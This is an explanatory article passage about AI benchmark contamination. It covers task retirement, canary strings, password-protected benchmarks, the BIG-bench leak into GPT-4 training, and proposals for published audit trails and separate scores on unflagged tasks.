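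Rerunning agents is expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run for the version 4.0 leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Regularly removing tasks that every leading model solves also keeps scores lower, so a chart of scores across versions would understate progress.

Retiring tasks removes only the leaks that maintainers know about. On the 66 remaining tasks, an AI judge found hidden rules in 34 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists. Old versions also stay in use. Harbor still has a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 22 entries and a top score of 87.4% in September 2026.

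SWE-bench Verified also stayed in use after OpenAI abandoned it. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, or 475 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, so the model must have passed at least 57 of those. It may have memorised or guessed what their tests required, or OpenAI may have judged some of the faults too harshly.

### Marker strings and password protection

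Developers who publish their tasks can still make them easier to keep out of training data. They can put a long random marker string, often called a canary, in every benchmark file so that companies that train models can discard any document containing it. OpenAI recommends strict use of these filters, along with password protection for published benchmarks. A researcher with the password can open an encrypted archive of solutions, but a crawler collects only unreadable data.

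Neither a marker nor a password protects a fix that was public before the benchmark existed. Django's repaired username validators, for example, contain no marker. Most copies and paraphrases of a task don't contain one either, and a password no longer protects the files once someone uploads them unpacked.

Little is known about how consistently companies filter out marked files, because they rarely disclose their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, carried a marker string, yet OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that parts of the benchmark had entered GPT-4's training data by accident. Outsiders can test a model by giving it the first half of a marker and asking for the rest. A correct answer shows that the model trained on text containing the marker, though this may have been a web page that quoted it rather than the benchmark, and a wrong answer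 doesn't show that the filter worked.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would be published with a record of the problems reviewers found in the benchmark, the tasks they removed, the unstated details the tests require, the steps the developers took to limit leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would also get a separate score. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks.

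In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) introduces a tool that finds names, file paths and exact messages that tests require but task descriptions omit. In SWE-Milestone, a software development benchmark, 25 of the 98 graded stages had a test that depended on a name or path agents could not infer. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the overall ranking but did change scores within projects.

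BenchChecker can provide the separate score. The top SWE-bench Verified submission that Wu and colleagues analysed, which uses Doubao-Seed, solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the 174 that BenchChecker did not flag. The difference is small given the second score's standard error of about 3 points, but reporting both scores lets readers judge how much the overall score depends on exposed tasks.

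AI companies still publish much less than this. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced the results of its two SWE-bench audits without listing its verdict on each task, so others can't exclude the faulty tasks and recalculate scores. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but did not describe the tasks or say how it had checked them. In a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic disclosed that its screens for memorisation had flagged some SWE-bench problems. Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes closer to the proposal, with a public record of reported faults and a list of changes for each task.

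Audit records can leak a benchmark's answers. Ding published the missing details with the audit, and a later model could learn the required names from them. The logs that Terminal-Bench collects to detect cheating contain complete solutions. Benchmark owners could encrypt this material before publishing it, or wait until they retire the tasks, but outsiders would then have to wait to check the scores.
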